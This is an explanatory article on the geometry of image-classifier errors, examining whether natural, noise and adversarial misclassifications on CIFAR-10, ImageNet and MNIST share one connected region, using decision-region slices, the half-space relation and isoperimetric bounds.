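# Whether adversarial and natural misclassifications share one connected error region in input space

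## Misclassified inputs and what it means for them to be connected

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Even good classifiers mislabel some ordinary photographs, and they label others correctly only until someone adds random noise. For most photographs that a standard network labels correctly, a deliberate search will also find a slightly altered copy, often indistinguishable from the original by eye, that the network mislabels.

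Researchers have mostly studied these failures separately, with one community working on noise and blur and another on deliberate attacks. But both study points in the space of all possible images, which raises the question of whether the misclassified points form one connected region or many separate ones.

### Images as points

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, scaled here from 0 to 1, so a picture is a point with 3,072 coordinates. The version of ImageNet used in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* had 1,000 classes and 1.3 million training images, and a picture at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates. The input space is the set of all such points,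 and nearly all of them look like static.

The classifier is a function f on this space. For any input x, the network computes one score per class, and the predicted label f(x) is the class with the highest score. Every input gets a label, even static, so the classifier divides the whole space into decision regions, one per label, as Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017). Two regions meet at a decision boundary, a surface where their classes tie for the highest score. This surface has one dimension fewer than the space. The "cat" region contains every input the network labels "cat", whether or not it shows a cat.

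There are two common ways to measure how far apart two images are. The l2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. The l-infinity distance is the largest difference in any single coordinate. The two can rank the same changes differently. Turning one black pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture white moves the picture by √3, about 1.73, in l2, and by 1, the most possible, in l-infinity. Shifting every coordinate by 8/255, which is hard to see, moves it almost the same distance in l2 (1.74) but only 0.03 in l-infinity. On ImageNet the same shift is about 12 in l2, because the images have 49 times as many coordinates.

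### Natural, noise and adversarial errors

A natural error is an unmodified test image that the classifier gets wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used a CIFAR-10 network that was right on 95% of unmodified test images and an ImageNet network that was right on 75.9%. The CIFAR-10 network therefore made roughly 500 natural errors on a test set of 10,000. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the best accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images at about 100%, so natural errors on that dataset have become rare.

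A noise error is a misclassified input made by adding a random number to each coordinate of an image that the classifier gets right. The numbers are usually drawn from a bell curve (Gaussian noise).

Adversarial errors are found by deliberate search, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). As Durgule describes it in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), PGD repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, a number for how badly the output fits the true label. After each nudge, PGD pulls the image back inside a set distance limit around the original, commonly 8/255 in l-infinity for CIFAR-10. The search produces a single point, which is not guaranteed to be the nearest error, and a failed search does not prove that no error exists. Ford and colleagues could not compute the true distance to the nearest error and reported the nearest one their search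 found.

All of these names describe how somebody obtained an input, not where it lies in input space. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial example", noted in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that the field has no standard definition and preferred one based on intent, in which an adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. Under that definition, the change need not be small and the attacker need not succeed. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, also require that an adversarial example be crafted, but they require success too, and they reserve the word "grounded" for one that an attacker made from an existing harmless image. The same point could therefore be adversarial when a search finds it and a noise error when a random draw lands on it. This distinction is reasonable for security work, where intent matters, but it does not help to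 map where the errors are.

Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, used the potentially confusing term "natural adversarial" for an image that a network misclassifies but would classify correctly after an imperceptible change. Their networks judged attributes such as age and gender from photographs of faces, and nearly 73% of the training images they misclassified were of this kind. In those networks at least, natural errors mostly lay just across a boundary from the correct answer, but this does not show whether any two of them lay in the same region.

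### Wrong compared with what

Even with the search method fixed, people disagree about what makes its result an error. Let x be the original image, x′ the changed one, and c the true label, meaning the one a careful person would give. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in use:

- **Prediction change:** f(x′) ≠ f(x). The predicted label differs from the one the original got.
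- **Corrupted instance:** f(x′) ≠ c(x). The predicted label differs from the original's true label.
- **Error region:** f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The predicted label differs from the new input's own true label.

The definitions agree as long as the classifier was right about the original and the change leaves the true label alone. If either condition fails they can come apart:

| Original (true / predicted) | Changed input (true / predicted) | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
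|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat / cat | cat / dog | yes | yes | yes |
| cat / dog | cat / cat | yes | no | no |
| cat / dog | cat / dog | no | yes | yes |
| cat / cat | dog / dog | yes | yes | no |
| cat / cat | dog / cat | no | no | yes |

A changed input is adversarial under the prediction-change definition even when the change corrects a mistake, such as when the prediction for an image of a cat changes from "dog" to "cat". This is the case for the natural adversarial faces.

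Even when an attack is limited to a change of 8/255, it can turn a cat into a dog, so that the classifier's label "dog" is correct. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked their most robust CIFAR-10 network within that limit and showed the 2,629 images it got wrong to three people and to GPT-4. They counted 727 images that no longer fitted the original label. In 39% of those 727, most of the people chose the same label as the network, because the picture now clearly showed something else; the rest showed no clear object. All three people belonged to the research team, so the exact share is uncertain. The network had also been heavily trained on attacked images (adversarial training), and fooling it takes larger changes than fooling an ordinary network, so the problem is probably much smaller for ordinary networks.

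Diochnos and colleagues analysed the opposite case, where the true answer changes but the prediction does not, using a toy problem with random strings of bits. The true answer is "yes" when certain bits are all 1, and the classifier has learned a rule of the same form. Suppose the true rule depends on 2 bits, while the classifier checks 100, including those 2. Changing the classifier's prediction then takes about 50 flips on average. But for nearly every string, at most two flips will set the 2 real bits to 1, making the true answer "yes" while the classifier still returns "no". The classifier is therefore very robust if we count the flips needed to change its prediction, but fragile if we count the flips needed to reach the error region.

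Only the error-region definition makes the errors a fixed set, E = {x : f(x) ≠ c(x)}, because whether a point belongs to E depends on that point alone. Under the other definitions, x′ can be adversarial relative to one starting image but not another, so there is no single region whose pieces one could count. The error-region definition also sensibly gives a perfect classifier an empty error set, whereas the other definitions can still count inputs near its decision boundaries as adversarial.

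The error region is hard to measure because, as Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) pointed out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, true labels for the changed inputs are usually unavailable. Ford and colleagues define their error set as the points where the classifier is wrong, then assume that a corrupted image keeps the label of the clean image it came from. In effect, they use the corrupted-instance test as a stand-in for the error region. This is harmless for faint noise, but not for a path between two quite different pictures, because the true label must change or cease to exist somewhere along the path.

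### Inputs that show nothing recognisable

The midpoint of the straight line between a photograph of a panda and a photograph of a car looks like a double exposure of the two. Inputs farther from any photograph look like static. Conventions differ on whether such inputs have a true label.

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define the true label only for images that look realistic to people. An image of static therefore has no true label, and whatever label the network gives it is neither right nor wrong. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, include any input with a recognisable class, realistic or not. Fenaux and Kerschbaum define a true label for every possible input and add an extra symbol, ⊥, to the list of labels. They do not explain the symbol, but a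 natural reading is "no class". On that reading, every image of static is misclassified, since a CIFAR-10 classifier always outputs one of its ten classes.

If static counts as an error, the error set fills nearly the whole input space, and it would be surprising if two errors were not connected. If static is excluded, the error set may split into separate regions, because every input along a path between two errors must be both recognisable and misclassified.

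Experimenters determine an image's true class by asking people to label it. Song and colleagues had five workers label each image, gave them an "N/A" button for images that belonged to no class, and took the majority vote. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) set a stricter rule for its contest dataset, which kept an image only if every labeller agreed that it was obviously a bird or obviously a bicycle. Either procedure works for a few thousand separate images, but a path contains infinitely many, so experimenters can only check a sample of them.

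### Paths and components

A path from x to y is a continuous function r from the interval [0, 1] into input space with r(0) = x and r(1) = y. In *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018) call a set connected if any two of its points can be joined by a path that stays within the set. A component of a set is a connected subset that is not contained in any larger connected subset of that set.

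The path of misclassified inputs connecting two errors can have any shape or length, so errors that are far apart in input space can still belong to the same component. Errors that are very close can belong to different components if correctly labelled inputs separate them. Errors in the same component also need not be alike, since a path can start at a picture of a panda and end at a picture of a car.

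There are two questions about whether errors are connected. The same-label question is whether two inputs that both get the same wrong label, say "elephant", are joined by a path along which every input is labeled "elephant" and none really shows an elephant. The any-label question is whether two misclassified inputs are joined by a path along which every input gets some wrong label, which may change along the way. Where the label changes, the scores of two wrong labels tie, and the classifier is wrong however it breaks the tie, so that point is also in the error set. Every same-label path is an any-label path, but the reverse isn't always true.

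Fawzi and colleagues studied whether two inputs with the same predicted label are connected by a path inside that label's decision region. Such a path can pass through inputs that the classifier gets right, so it need not stay within the set of misclassified inputs.

### An example with three classes

Suppose inputs have only two coordinates, u and v, each running from 0 to 3, and the classes are cat, dog and frog. The true label depends only on u. The table shows the predicted labels arranged by u and v, with errors in bold.

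| | u < 1 (truly cat) | 1 ≤ u ≤ 2 (truly dog) | u > 2 (truly frog) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ≤ v ≤ 3 | cat | dog | frog |
| 1 ≤ v < 2 | cat | dog | **cat** |
| 0 ≤ v < 1 | **dog** | dog | **dog** |

The "dog" region is an upside-down T, made of the middle column and the two bottom corners. The region is connected, but the errors inside it form two separate pieces. P = (0.5, 0.5) is a cat labelled "dog", and Q = (2.5, 0.5) is a frog labelled "dog". The straight line from P to Q stays in the "dog" region, but between u = 1 and u = 2 it passes through correctly labelled dogs. No other path from P to Q stays within the errors either, because the bottom-left square, which contains P, has correctly labelled inputs above it and to its right, and the edge of the space on its other two sides.

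The input R = (2.5, 1.5) is a frog labelled "cat". Going straight up from Q to R, the label changes from "dog" to "cat" at v = 1, and every input on the way is misclassified. So Q shares a component with R, which has a different wrong label, but not with P, which has the same one.

P and Q become connected if we add one more row, for v between −1 and 0, where the classifier wrongly predicts "frog" in the first two columns and "cat" in the third. A path can then go down from P, along the new row and up to Q, through the labels "dog", "frog", "cat" and "dog" again, without meeting a correct prediction. The error set as a whole is now in one piece, although the errors labelled "dog" are still in two.

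Errors are easy to separate from each other in two dimensions. In CIFAR-10's input space, the barrier between P and Q would need at least 3,071 dimensions and no gaps, and a path between them could go in thousands of directions. This is some reason to expect real errors to be better connected than those in the table, but it doesn't prove that they are.

The claim to be tested comes from Ford and colleagues, who examined one flat slice through ImageNet's input space. The slice contained a natural error and an adversarial error, both wrongly labelled "elephant", and they judged that the two belong to the same connected component. They took this to suggest that defending against every content-preserving perturbation (any change that leaves what the picture shows intact) requires removing all errors out to distances comparable to those between unrelated images.

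## Two-dimensional slices through natural and adversarial errors

Ford and colleagues based their judgement about the two "elephant" errors on a slice, a flat two-dimensional cut through input space. Researchers call pictures of such slices church window plots because the coloured regions look like stained glass (*DeepAdversaries*, 2021).

### How a slice is made

Any three images that do not lie on one straight line determine a plane. Call the images A, B and C. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, used essentially this recipe:

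1. Subtract A from B, coordinate by coordinate. This difference gives the direction of the first axis.
2. Subtract A from C, and remove the part of this difference that runs along the first axis. What remains is perpendicular to the first axis and gives the second.
3. Lay a grid over the plane, run the network on the image at each grid point, and colour the point by the label the network returns.

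The colour at position (s, t) is the label f(A + s·u₁ + t·u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the two axes, scaled to length 1. Distances in the picture then equal l2 distances between images. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) note in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that other methods, which project the whole space onto two dimensions, distort distances and can put very different images on the same spot.

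Every point in a slice is a blend of A, B and C, with weights that add up to 1. Inside the triangle formed by the three images, no weight is negative, so the blend is a valid image. Outside the triangle, at least one weight is negative, and some pixel values may fall below 0 or above 1.

The choice of plane strongly affects what a slice shows. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) reproduced four slices through the input space around one image. The boundary is sharply curved in two of them, flat in a third, and far from the image in the fourth, whose axes are random directions. Somepalli and colleagues also took planes through CIFAR-10 images whose pixels they had shuffled, and found large, smooth regions with hardly any structure.

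### Noise errors and adversarial errors in one patch

Each of the two slices in the main text of Ford and colleagues' paper passes through a clean test image and two errors made from it, a noise error and an adversarial error. They found the adversarial error with a targeted search, which looks for an input that the model gives one particular wrong label.

| | CIFAR-10 slice | ImageNet slice (a panda) |
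|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Typical distance from the clean image to a noisy copy | 2.22 | 31.4 |
| Noisy copies given the wrong label | 0.21% ("frog") | 0.1% ("miniature poodle") |
| Predicted distance to a flat boundary | 0.081 | 0.246 |
| Distance to the adversarial error | 0.159 | 0.189 |

In both slices, the noise error and the adversarial error lie in the same patch of errors. Its edge is nearly straight, so the patch looks like a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary). The adversarial error is closer to the clean image than the noise error is, by a factor of about 14 in the CIFAR-10 slice and about 166 in the ImageNet slice. Ford and colleagues saw nothing in these slices other than this distance to distinguish the adversarial error from the rest of the patch.

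The predicted distances come from a formula, derived in the next section, that converts an error rate in noise into a distance. The CIFAR-10 numbers do not fit this formula. An error rate of 0.21% at this noise level would put a flat boundary at about 0.115, and a distance of 0.081 would need an error rate of about 2.1%, so one of the printed numbers is probably wrong. Depending on which number is wrong, the search found its error at either 1.4 or 2 times the predicted distance. Both are close compared with the distance to a noisy copy, which is typically 2.22.

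For the panda, Ford and colleagues also ran an untargeted search, which accepts any wrong label. It found an image labelled "indri" (a kind of lemur) at a distance of only 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. This does not refute the prediction, which used only the rate of "miniature poodle" errors. But the indri error does not appear in the slice, so a reader who saw only the slice would think the nearest error was about eight times farther away than it is.

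### The average of many noise errors

Ford and colleagues drew more slices around a single CIFAR-10 test image, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The network misclassified about 1.7% of the noisy copies, which were typically a distance of about 2.8 from the clean image. They then averaged many of the misclassified copies pixel by pixel. The network also misclassified this average, which was only 0.33 from the clean image.

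Averaging cancels the parts of the noise that point in unrelated directions and keeps whatever the errors have in common. If the noise errors sat in small pockets scattered evenly around the clean image, their average would be very close to the clean image and would probably get the right label. The average is misclassified, which suggests that most of the errors lie on the same side of the clean image. This does not prove that they form one connected region, since several separate pockets on that side could also have a misclassified average.

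The same slice contains the closest adversarial error the search found, at a distance of 0.12. The network gave the clean image its correct label with a probability of 99.9995%, and gave the adversarial error its wrong label with a probability of 61.4%. Moving the adversarial error another 0.07 in the same direction raised that probability to 99%. So this adversarial error lies just inside the edge of a region of errors, rather than at an isolated point, and the network becomes very confident in the wrong answer a short distance further in.

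### Slices where the errors look less connected

One slice passes through the same clean image and two random noise errors. Both errors lie very close to the decision boundary, but the boundary does not seem to come near the clean image. This looks like a contradiction, because an adversarial error lies only 0.12 from that image.

A flat boundary would produce this picture. Each noise error is about 2.8 from the clean image, and two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. If the boundary in the slice is a straight line passing close to both errors, its nearest point to the clean image is roughly halfway between them, at a distance of 2.8/√2, or about 2. The shortest path from the clean image to the boundary is almost perpendicular to the slice, so the slice misses it. For a similar reason, slices along two random directions usually make the boundary look far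 away, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues observed.

Another slice contains a noise error and an adversarial error with different wrong labels. Ford and colleagues included it to show that not every such slice looks like the two in their main text. They also tried pepper noise, which blackens random pixels, and chose one noise error with the same label as the adversarial error and another with a different wrong label.

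Two errors with different labels can still belong to one component of the error set if their regions touch, in that slice or anywhere else. The pictures in the main text are neat partly because the person running a targeted search can choose the label. They can't choose the labels of errors produced by random noise, and some of those errors will have other labels.

### The slice with a natural error

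Only one of the slices contains a natural error. This slice again uses the panda as its clean image, but covers a much larger area of input space than the earlier panda slice. The second image is the natural error, which the network labels "elephant". Ford and colleagues made the third by altering the panda so that it was far from the original in l2 distance but still looked similar. The network also labels this image "elephant".

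A change can be large in l2 without hiding what the picture shows. Brightening every coordinate of a 224-by-224 picture by 0.1 moves it an l2 distance of about 39, roughly 200 times the distance to the adversarial error in the earlier panda slice. In the "elephant" slice, the altered panda is farther from the original panda than the natural error is, even though the natural error is a different photograph.

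Both errors lie in one patch labelled "elephant", and Ford and colleagues wrote that the two errors "clearly belong to the same connected component". Because the patch has a single label, the picture suggests that this pair is connected whether the region must have one wrong label throughout or may include several. Their conclusion about defences, which a later section examines, also relies on the large distances in this slice.

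This connection differs from the one in the noise slices because the path has to go from a panda to an unrelated picture. Both errors in those slices are altered copies of the same photograph, and the changes are small enough that nobody would dispute the true label.

### What a path or a gap in a slice proves

A single two-dimensional slice can prove that two errors are connected, because a path in the slice is also a path in the full input space. If every image along the path is an error, its two ends belong to the same component, regardless of the other 3,070 dimensions of CIFAR-10's input space (or 150,526 of ImageNet's).

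A single two-dimensional slice cannot prove that two errors are disconnected. A flat cut through both arms of a horseshoe shows two separate pieces of metal, because the bend that joins them lies outside the cut. In one slice through the input space of a network trained on ImageNet, Fawzi and colleagues found that the straight line between two images with the same predicted label passed through four other decision regions. They also found a path between the images that left the plane of the slice and stayed inside the region for that label. Even if Ford and colleagues' slice had shown their two "elephant" errors in separate patches, the errors could still have been connected outside it.

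Even a path that looks unbroken may have gaps, because the computer colours only the grid points. Somepalli and colleagues used 2,500 points per slice when they compared networks. If those points formed a 50-by-50 grid just wide enough to hold the circle of typical noisy copies in the first CIFAR-10 slice, neighbouring points would be about 0.09 apart. Around the CIFAR-10 image used for the average, the network goes from near-certainty in the right label to 99% confidence in a wrong one within 0.19, so its prediction could change substantially between neighbouring points on that grid. In a slice as large as the "elephant" one, the points would be much farther apart unless there were many more of them.

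However, a gap could separate two errors within the slice only if it crossed the whole patch without touching a grid point, so it would have to be a very thin strip. Such a strip seems unlikely, but the picture alone does not rule it out.

*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes the decision boundary inside a slice exactly, up to rounding error, without a grid. The method works for the many networks built from piecewise-linear parts, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line, and these lines cut the slice into polygons. Within a polygon, the first layer's output is a linear function of the input, so the second layer's units also switch along straight lines and cut the polygon into smaller ones. After the last layer, the decision boundary in each polygon it crosses is a straight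 segment. For a network with 138 million parameters, the method took about seven minutes to find 1,000 polygons. A large slice may contain many more, but checking a narrow band around one path would be enough to tell whether that path crosses the boundary.

### Whether every blend on the path is an error

An exact calculation would show which images get the label "elephant", but not whether that label is wrong for all of them. This hardly matters in the noise slices, where the images along a path are slightly noisy versions of one photograph. It matters more in the "elephant" slice, where the images between the altered panda and the natural error are blends of the two.

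Ford and colleagues assume that an altered image keeps its original's label, but a blend of two photographs has two originals, so this assumption does not determine the blend's label. If the natural error were a photograph of a car, for example, a halfway blend could keep the label "panda" or "car". "Elephant" would be wrong in either case, and also if the blend counted as both a panda and a car.

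The path could still be broken if some blends have no true label. Song and colleagues give true labels only to images that look realistic. Under that convention, many of the blends that look like double exposures would not count as errors, so this path would leave the error set. The two errors could then be connected only by another path made entirely of realistic images that the network gets wrong, and the slice gives no evidence of one.

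The other possibility is that a blend really does show an elephant. *GenLabel* (2022) uses the term "manifold intrusion" for a blend of two classes that coincides with a real example of a third. With 150,528 coordinates per image, a blend is extremely unlikely to match a photograph of an elephant exactly, but people can recognise an object without an exact match. In the experiments of *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (2022), people who labelled blended images often gave some probability to classes other than the two in the blend. They might not have named an elephant here, but their answers show that we cannot infer a blend's true label from its two source classes alone.

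It seems reasonable to count the blends as errors as long as nobody sees an elephant in them, because the network's label is then wrong for each one. A simple test would be to show people a few dozen images from along the path and ask whether any of them shows an elephant. Asking them whether they recognise anything at all would show how much of the path still counts as an error under the stricter convention.

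### From one pair to a general claim

Even if every blend counts, the slice connects only one natural error to one adversarial error in one network. The pair was also not chosen at random. Ford and colleagues deliberately made an adversarial error that would stay visually similar at a large distance, and showed it beside a natural error with the same label. The result shows that such a connection can exist, but not how common it is.

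Somepalli and colleagues give some reason to expect differences between networks. They compared how seven network designs classified points on the same plane through three CIFAR-10 images. The convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the image, produced similar class regions, while a plain fully connected network produced much more fragmented ones. Two designs of other kinds had an "automobile" region that the convolutional networks lacked. Retraining the same design from a different random start also changed some classifications. Two copies of ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, agreed on about 84% of the points in a slice on average, and two copies of a vision transformer agreed on about 75%.

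The connection may also have nothing to do with errors. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) report that inputs with similar predictions are generally joined by nearly straight paths. If so, two inputs that the network labels "elephant" would probably be connected whether it was right about both, one or neither. The slice would still be correct, but it would show how networks treat any two inputs with the same label rather than a special connection between natural and adversarial errors.

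A larger survey of slices could measure how common such connections are. Somepalli and colleagues counted the connected patches in 1,000 slices for each network they studied, but they grouped points by predicted label, not by whether the label was correct. The same procedure could use planes through a clean image, a natural error and an adversarial error, and count how often the two errors share a patch of wrong answers. Errors that look separate in a slice may still be connected outside it, so the resulting share would be a minimum for the pairs sampled, provided that the grid misses no gaps and the true labels of the blended images are clear.

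## How the error rate in noise predicts the nearest adversarial error

In the two slices that join a noise error to an adversarial error, the patch of errors has a nearly straight edge. If that edge were exactly flat in every dimension, the share of noisy copies of an input that the network misclassifies would determine the distance from that input to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues used this idea to argue that adversarial errors are no closer than expected from how often the same networks fail in noise.

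### The half-space relation

Let x₀ be an image the classifier gets right, and let d be the l2 distance from x₀ to a flat boundary beyond which every input is misclassified. Let σ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. Only the component of the noise directed toward the boundary affects whether a noisy copy crosses it, because moving parallel to a flat boundary never crosses it. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so this component is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many coordinates the image has. A noisy copy is misclassified exactly when this component is larger than d.

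Write Φ(t) for the probability that a bell-curve number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. The error rate in noise, μ, is then Φ(−d/σ), and solving for the distance gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, maps a probability to the matching value of t. Its value is negative for any error rate below one half, so the minus sign makes d positive.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong when σ is 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. The squared length of the noise is a sum of 3,072 squares that average σ² each, so a typical noisy copy is about σ√3072, or 5.54, away. That is about 24 times as far as the nearest error. With only three coordinates, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the boundary. This is because the length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, while d does not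 depend on that number.

The distance also responds very slowly to improvements in the error rate:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to a flat boundary | Distance if σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 0.13 |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ | 0.60 |

Even in very heavy noise, with σ at 0.6, the nearest error would be more than 5 away only if the error rate were below 10⁻¹⁵. On ImageNet, Ford and colleagues found that changes smaller than 5 are almost imperceptible, even when chosen to make the image look as different as possible.

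### Tests on trained networks

Neural networks don't have perfectly flat boundaries, so the relation has to be tested. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong. They then ran PGD from the clean image and recorded the distance to the nearest error it found. If the boundary were flat, this distance would be 2.33 times the noise level. They tested ordinary networks and networks trained on noisy images for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 only.

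Most points fell close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, and its errors were farther away than predicted. The fit is hard to judge because the results appear only as a plot, with no numerical measure of fit. Each point also gives the medians for a group of 50 images, which hides much of the variation between images. The search stopped at a distance of 1, so it could not check the prediction for any image whose 1% noise level was above 0.43.

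The panda from the earlier slice shows how far a single image might depart from the line. Its nearest known error, labelled "indri", is 0.024 away. If the boundary of the "indri" region were flat at that distance, the network would label about 38% of the panda's noisy copies "indri" at the noise level used there. If it doesn't, the boundary near that error is strongly curved.

A network that Madry and colleagues adversarially trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, clearly breaks the pattern. It resists small changes to every pixel, but in noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 its accuracy was only 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. In pepper noise its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network.

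The likely reason is that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and the network seems to have learned to round each pixel to one or the other. A change that pushes no pixel past the rounding cut-off then has no effect, even if an attacker chose it. Random noise does push some pixels past the cut-off. If the cut-off were 0.5, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 would do this to about one pixel in 20. The safe region around each digit is then shaped more like a box than like the space on one side of a plane, so the error rate in noise no longer gives the distance to the nearest error.

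### A limit that holds for any error set

The half-space relation assumes a shape for the error set. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, makes no such assumption. Let E be any error set, let μ be the probability that a noisy copy of x₀ lands in it, and let E_ε be the set of all points within a distance ε of E. Then the probability of landing in E_ε is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ),

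and a half-space gives exactly this value. In other words, of all the error sets with the same error rate, half-spaces grow most slowly when we expand them.

Ford and colleagues explain the idea with the simpler problem of enclosing a fixed area of land with as little fence as possible, for which the best shape is a circle. Expanding a shape by a tiny amount adds a thin band along its edge, so the shape with the shortest edge gains the least area. In the Gaussian version, each stretch of edge is weighted by how likely the noise is to land there, and the shape with the least weighted edge is a half-space.

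A standard proof of this starts with a very high-dimensional sphere. Among regions of equal size on the sphere, the one that grows most slowly is a cap, the part that a flat cut slices off. A few coordinates of a random point on the sphere behave like Gaussian noise, and in those coordinates a cap becomes a half-space.

Setting the expression above to one half gives ε = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ). For any classifier, at least half of all noisy copies are therefore within this distance of an error. The half-space relation gives the same value for the distance from the clean image to the nearest error, but only when the boundary is flat. The theorem applies to a boundary of any shape, but it bounds only the distance from a typical noisy copy.

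As an extreme example, suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is right about everything within 5.71 of the clean image and wrong about everything beyond. At σ = 0.1, it misclassifies 1% of noisy copies. A typical noisy copy is about 0.17 from an error, which satisfies the theorem. But the clean image is 5.71 from its nearest error, about 25 times the distance that the half-space relation predicts. An error rate in noise therefore guarantees small adversarial changes only for noisy images. The evidence that such changes also exist for clean images comes from experiments on trained networks.

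Ford and colleagues compared five networks with this limit as well. For each test image, they made 1,000 noisy copies, used PGD to search for the nearest error to each copy, and took the median distance. They judged that the networks were already close to the limit, so a network could move errors much farther from noisy images only by making fewer mistakes in noise. But PGD can miss the nearest error and overestimate the distance, so the networks may be farther from the limit than they appear.

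### Two concentric spheres

The theorem concerns noisy copies of a single image. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (often cited as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) asked whether a similar limit could hold for a whole dataset. They invented a task in which the true label is always unambiguous. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to predict which sphere the point is on.

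"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points to tell two concentric spheres apart. It made no errors on 10 million fresh points from each sphere. A version of PGD that could move only along the sphere it started on, so that the true label could not change, still found errors. On the inner sphere, these errors were on average only 0.18 from a random point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

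"Adversarial Spheres" proves a theorem that explains how errors can be rare but still close to most points. If a classifier misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most roughly −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. Each coordinate of a random point on the sphere behaves like Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/√n, so nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator. Even a cap that covers a small share of the surface must therefore extend almost to the equator. In 500 dimensions, the bound is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and about 0.23 for an error rate of 1 in 10 million.

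The errors also occurred in more than one design. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, and those whose error rates were high enough to measure came close to the limit. But one design, a simple network that squares its hidden values, made no errors when it had unlimited training data.

### Whether real images force errors to be close

Gilmer and colleagues found that a classifier's natural errors on MNIST do not by themselves guarantee an adversarial error near almost every digit, as they would if the images were spread out like points on these spheres. They looked for a half-space that contained 1% of the digits and was as far as possible from the rest, and the one they found was an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, and an adversarially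 trained one with an error rate of 1.4% had them at about 5.0. So a classifier could have about the same error rate as these networks and still have errors much farther from the digits than the ordinary network's.

Half-spaces with the same error rate can be at different average distances from the images, because images vary far more in some directions than in others. A half-space facing the direction of greatest variation is far from most digits. One facing a direction in which the digits hardly vary contained only 0.01% of them, yet was on average 0.084 away. On a sphere, all directions are alike, so every half-space with the same error rate is equally close.

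Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this into a general method that searches for a set that contains at least a given share of the images and grows as little as possible when expanded by the change allowed to an attacker. They built the sets from boxes for l-infinity changes and from balls for l2 changes. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found sets that grew far less. In the table, the first number in each pair is the share of test images inside the set, and the second is the share inside after expansion.

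| Dataset and largest change per coordinate | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Prescott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

On MNIST, an attack with changes of up to 0.3 fooled Madry and colleagues' network on 10.70% of digits. The best set made of boxes with a similar error rate grew to 8.28% when expanded by the same amount, so Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that the network was close to the best possible. The newer half-space results suggest that it was not, and that the earlier search missed better sets.

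On CIFAR-10 the gap was large even with boxes. Madry and colleagues' network misclassified 12.70% of clean images and 52.96% of attacked ones, while a set of boxes that held 14.22% of the images held only 29.21% after it was expanded. The distribution of the images therefore cannot account for most of the network's adversarial errors.

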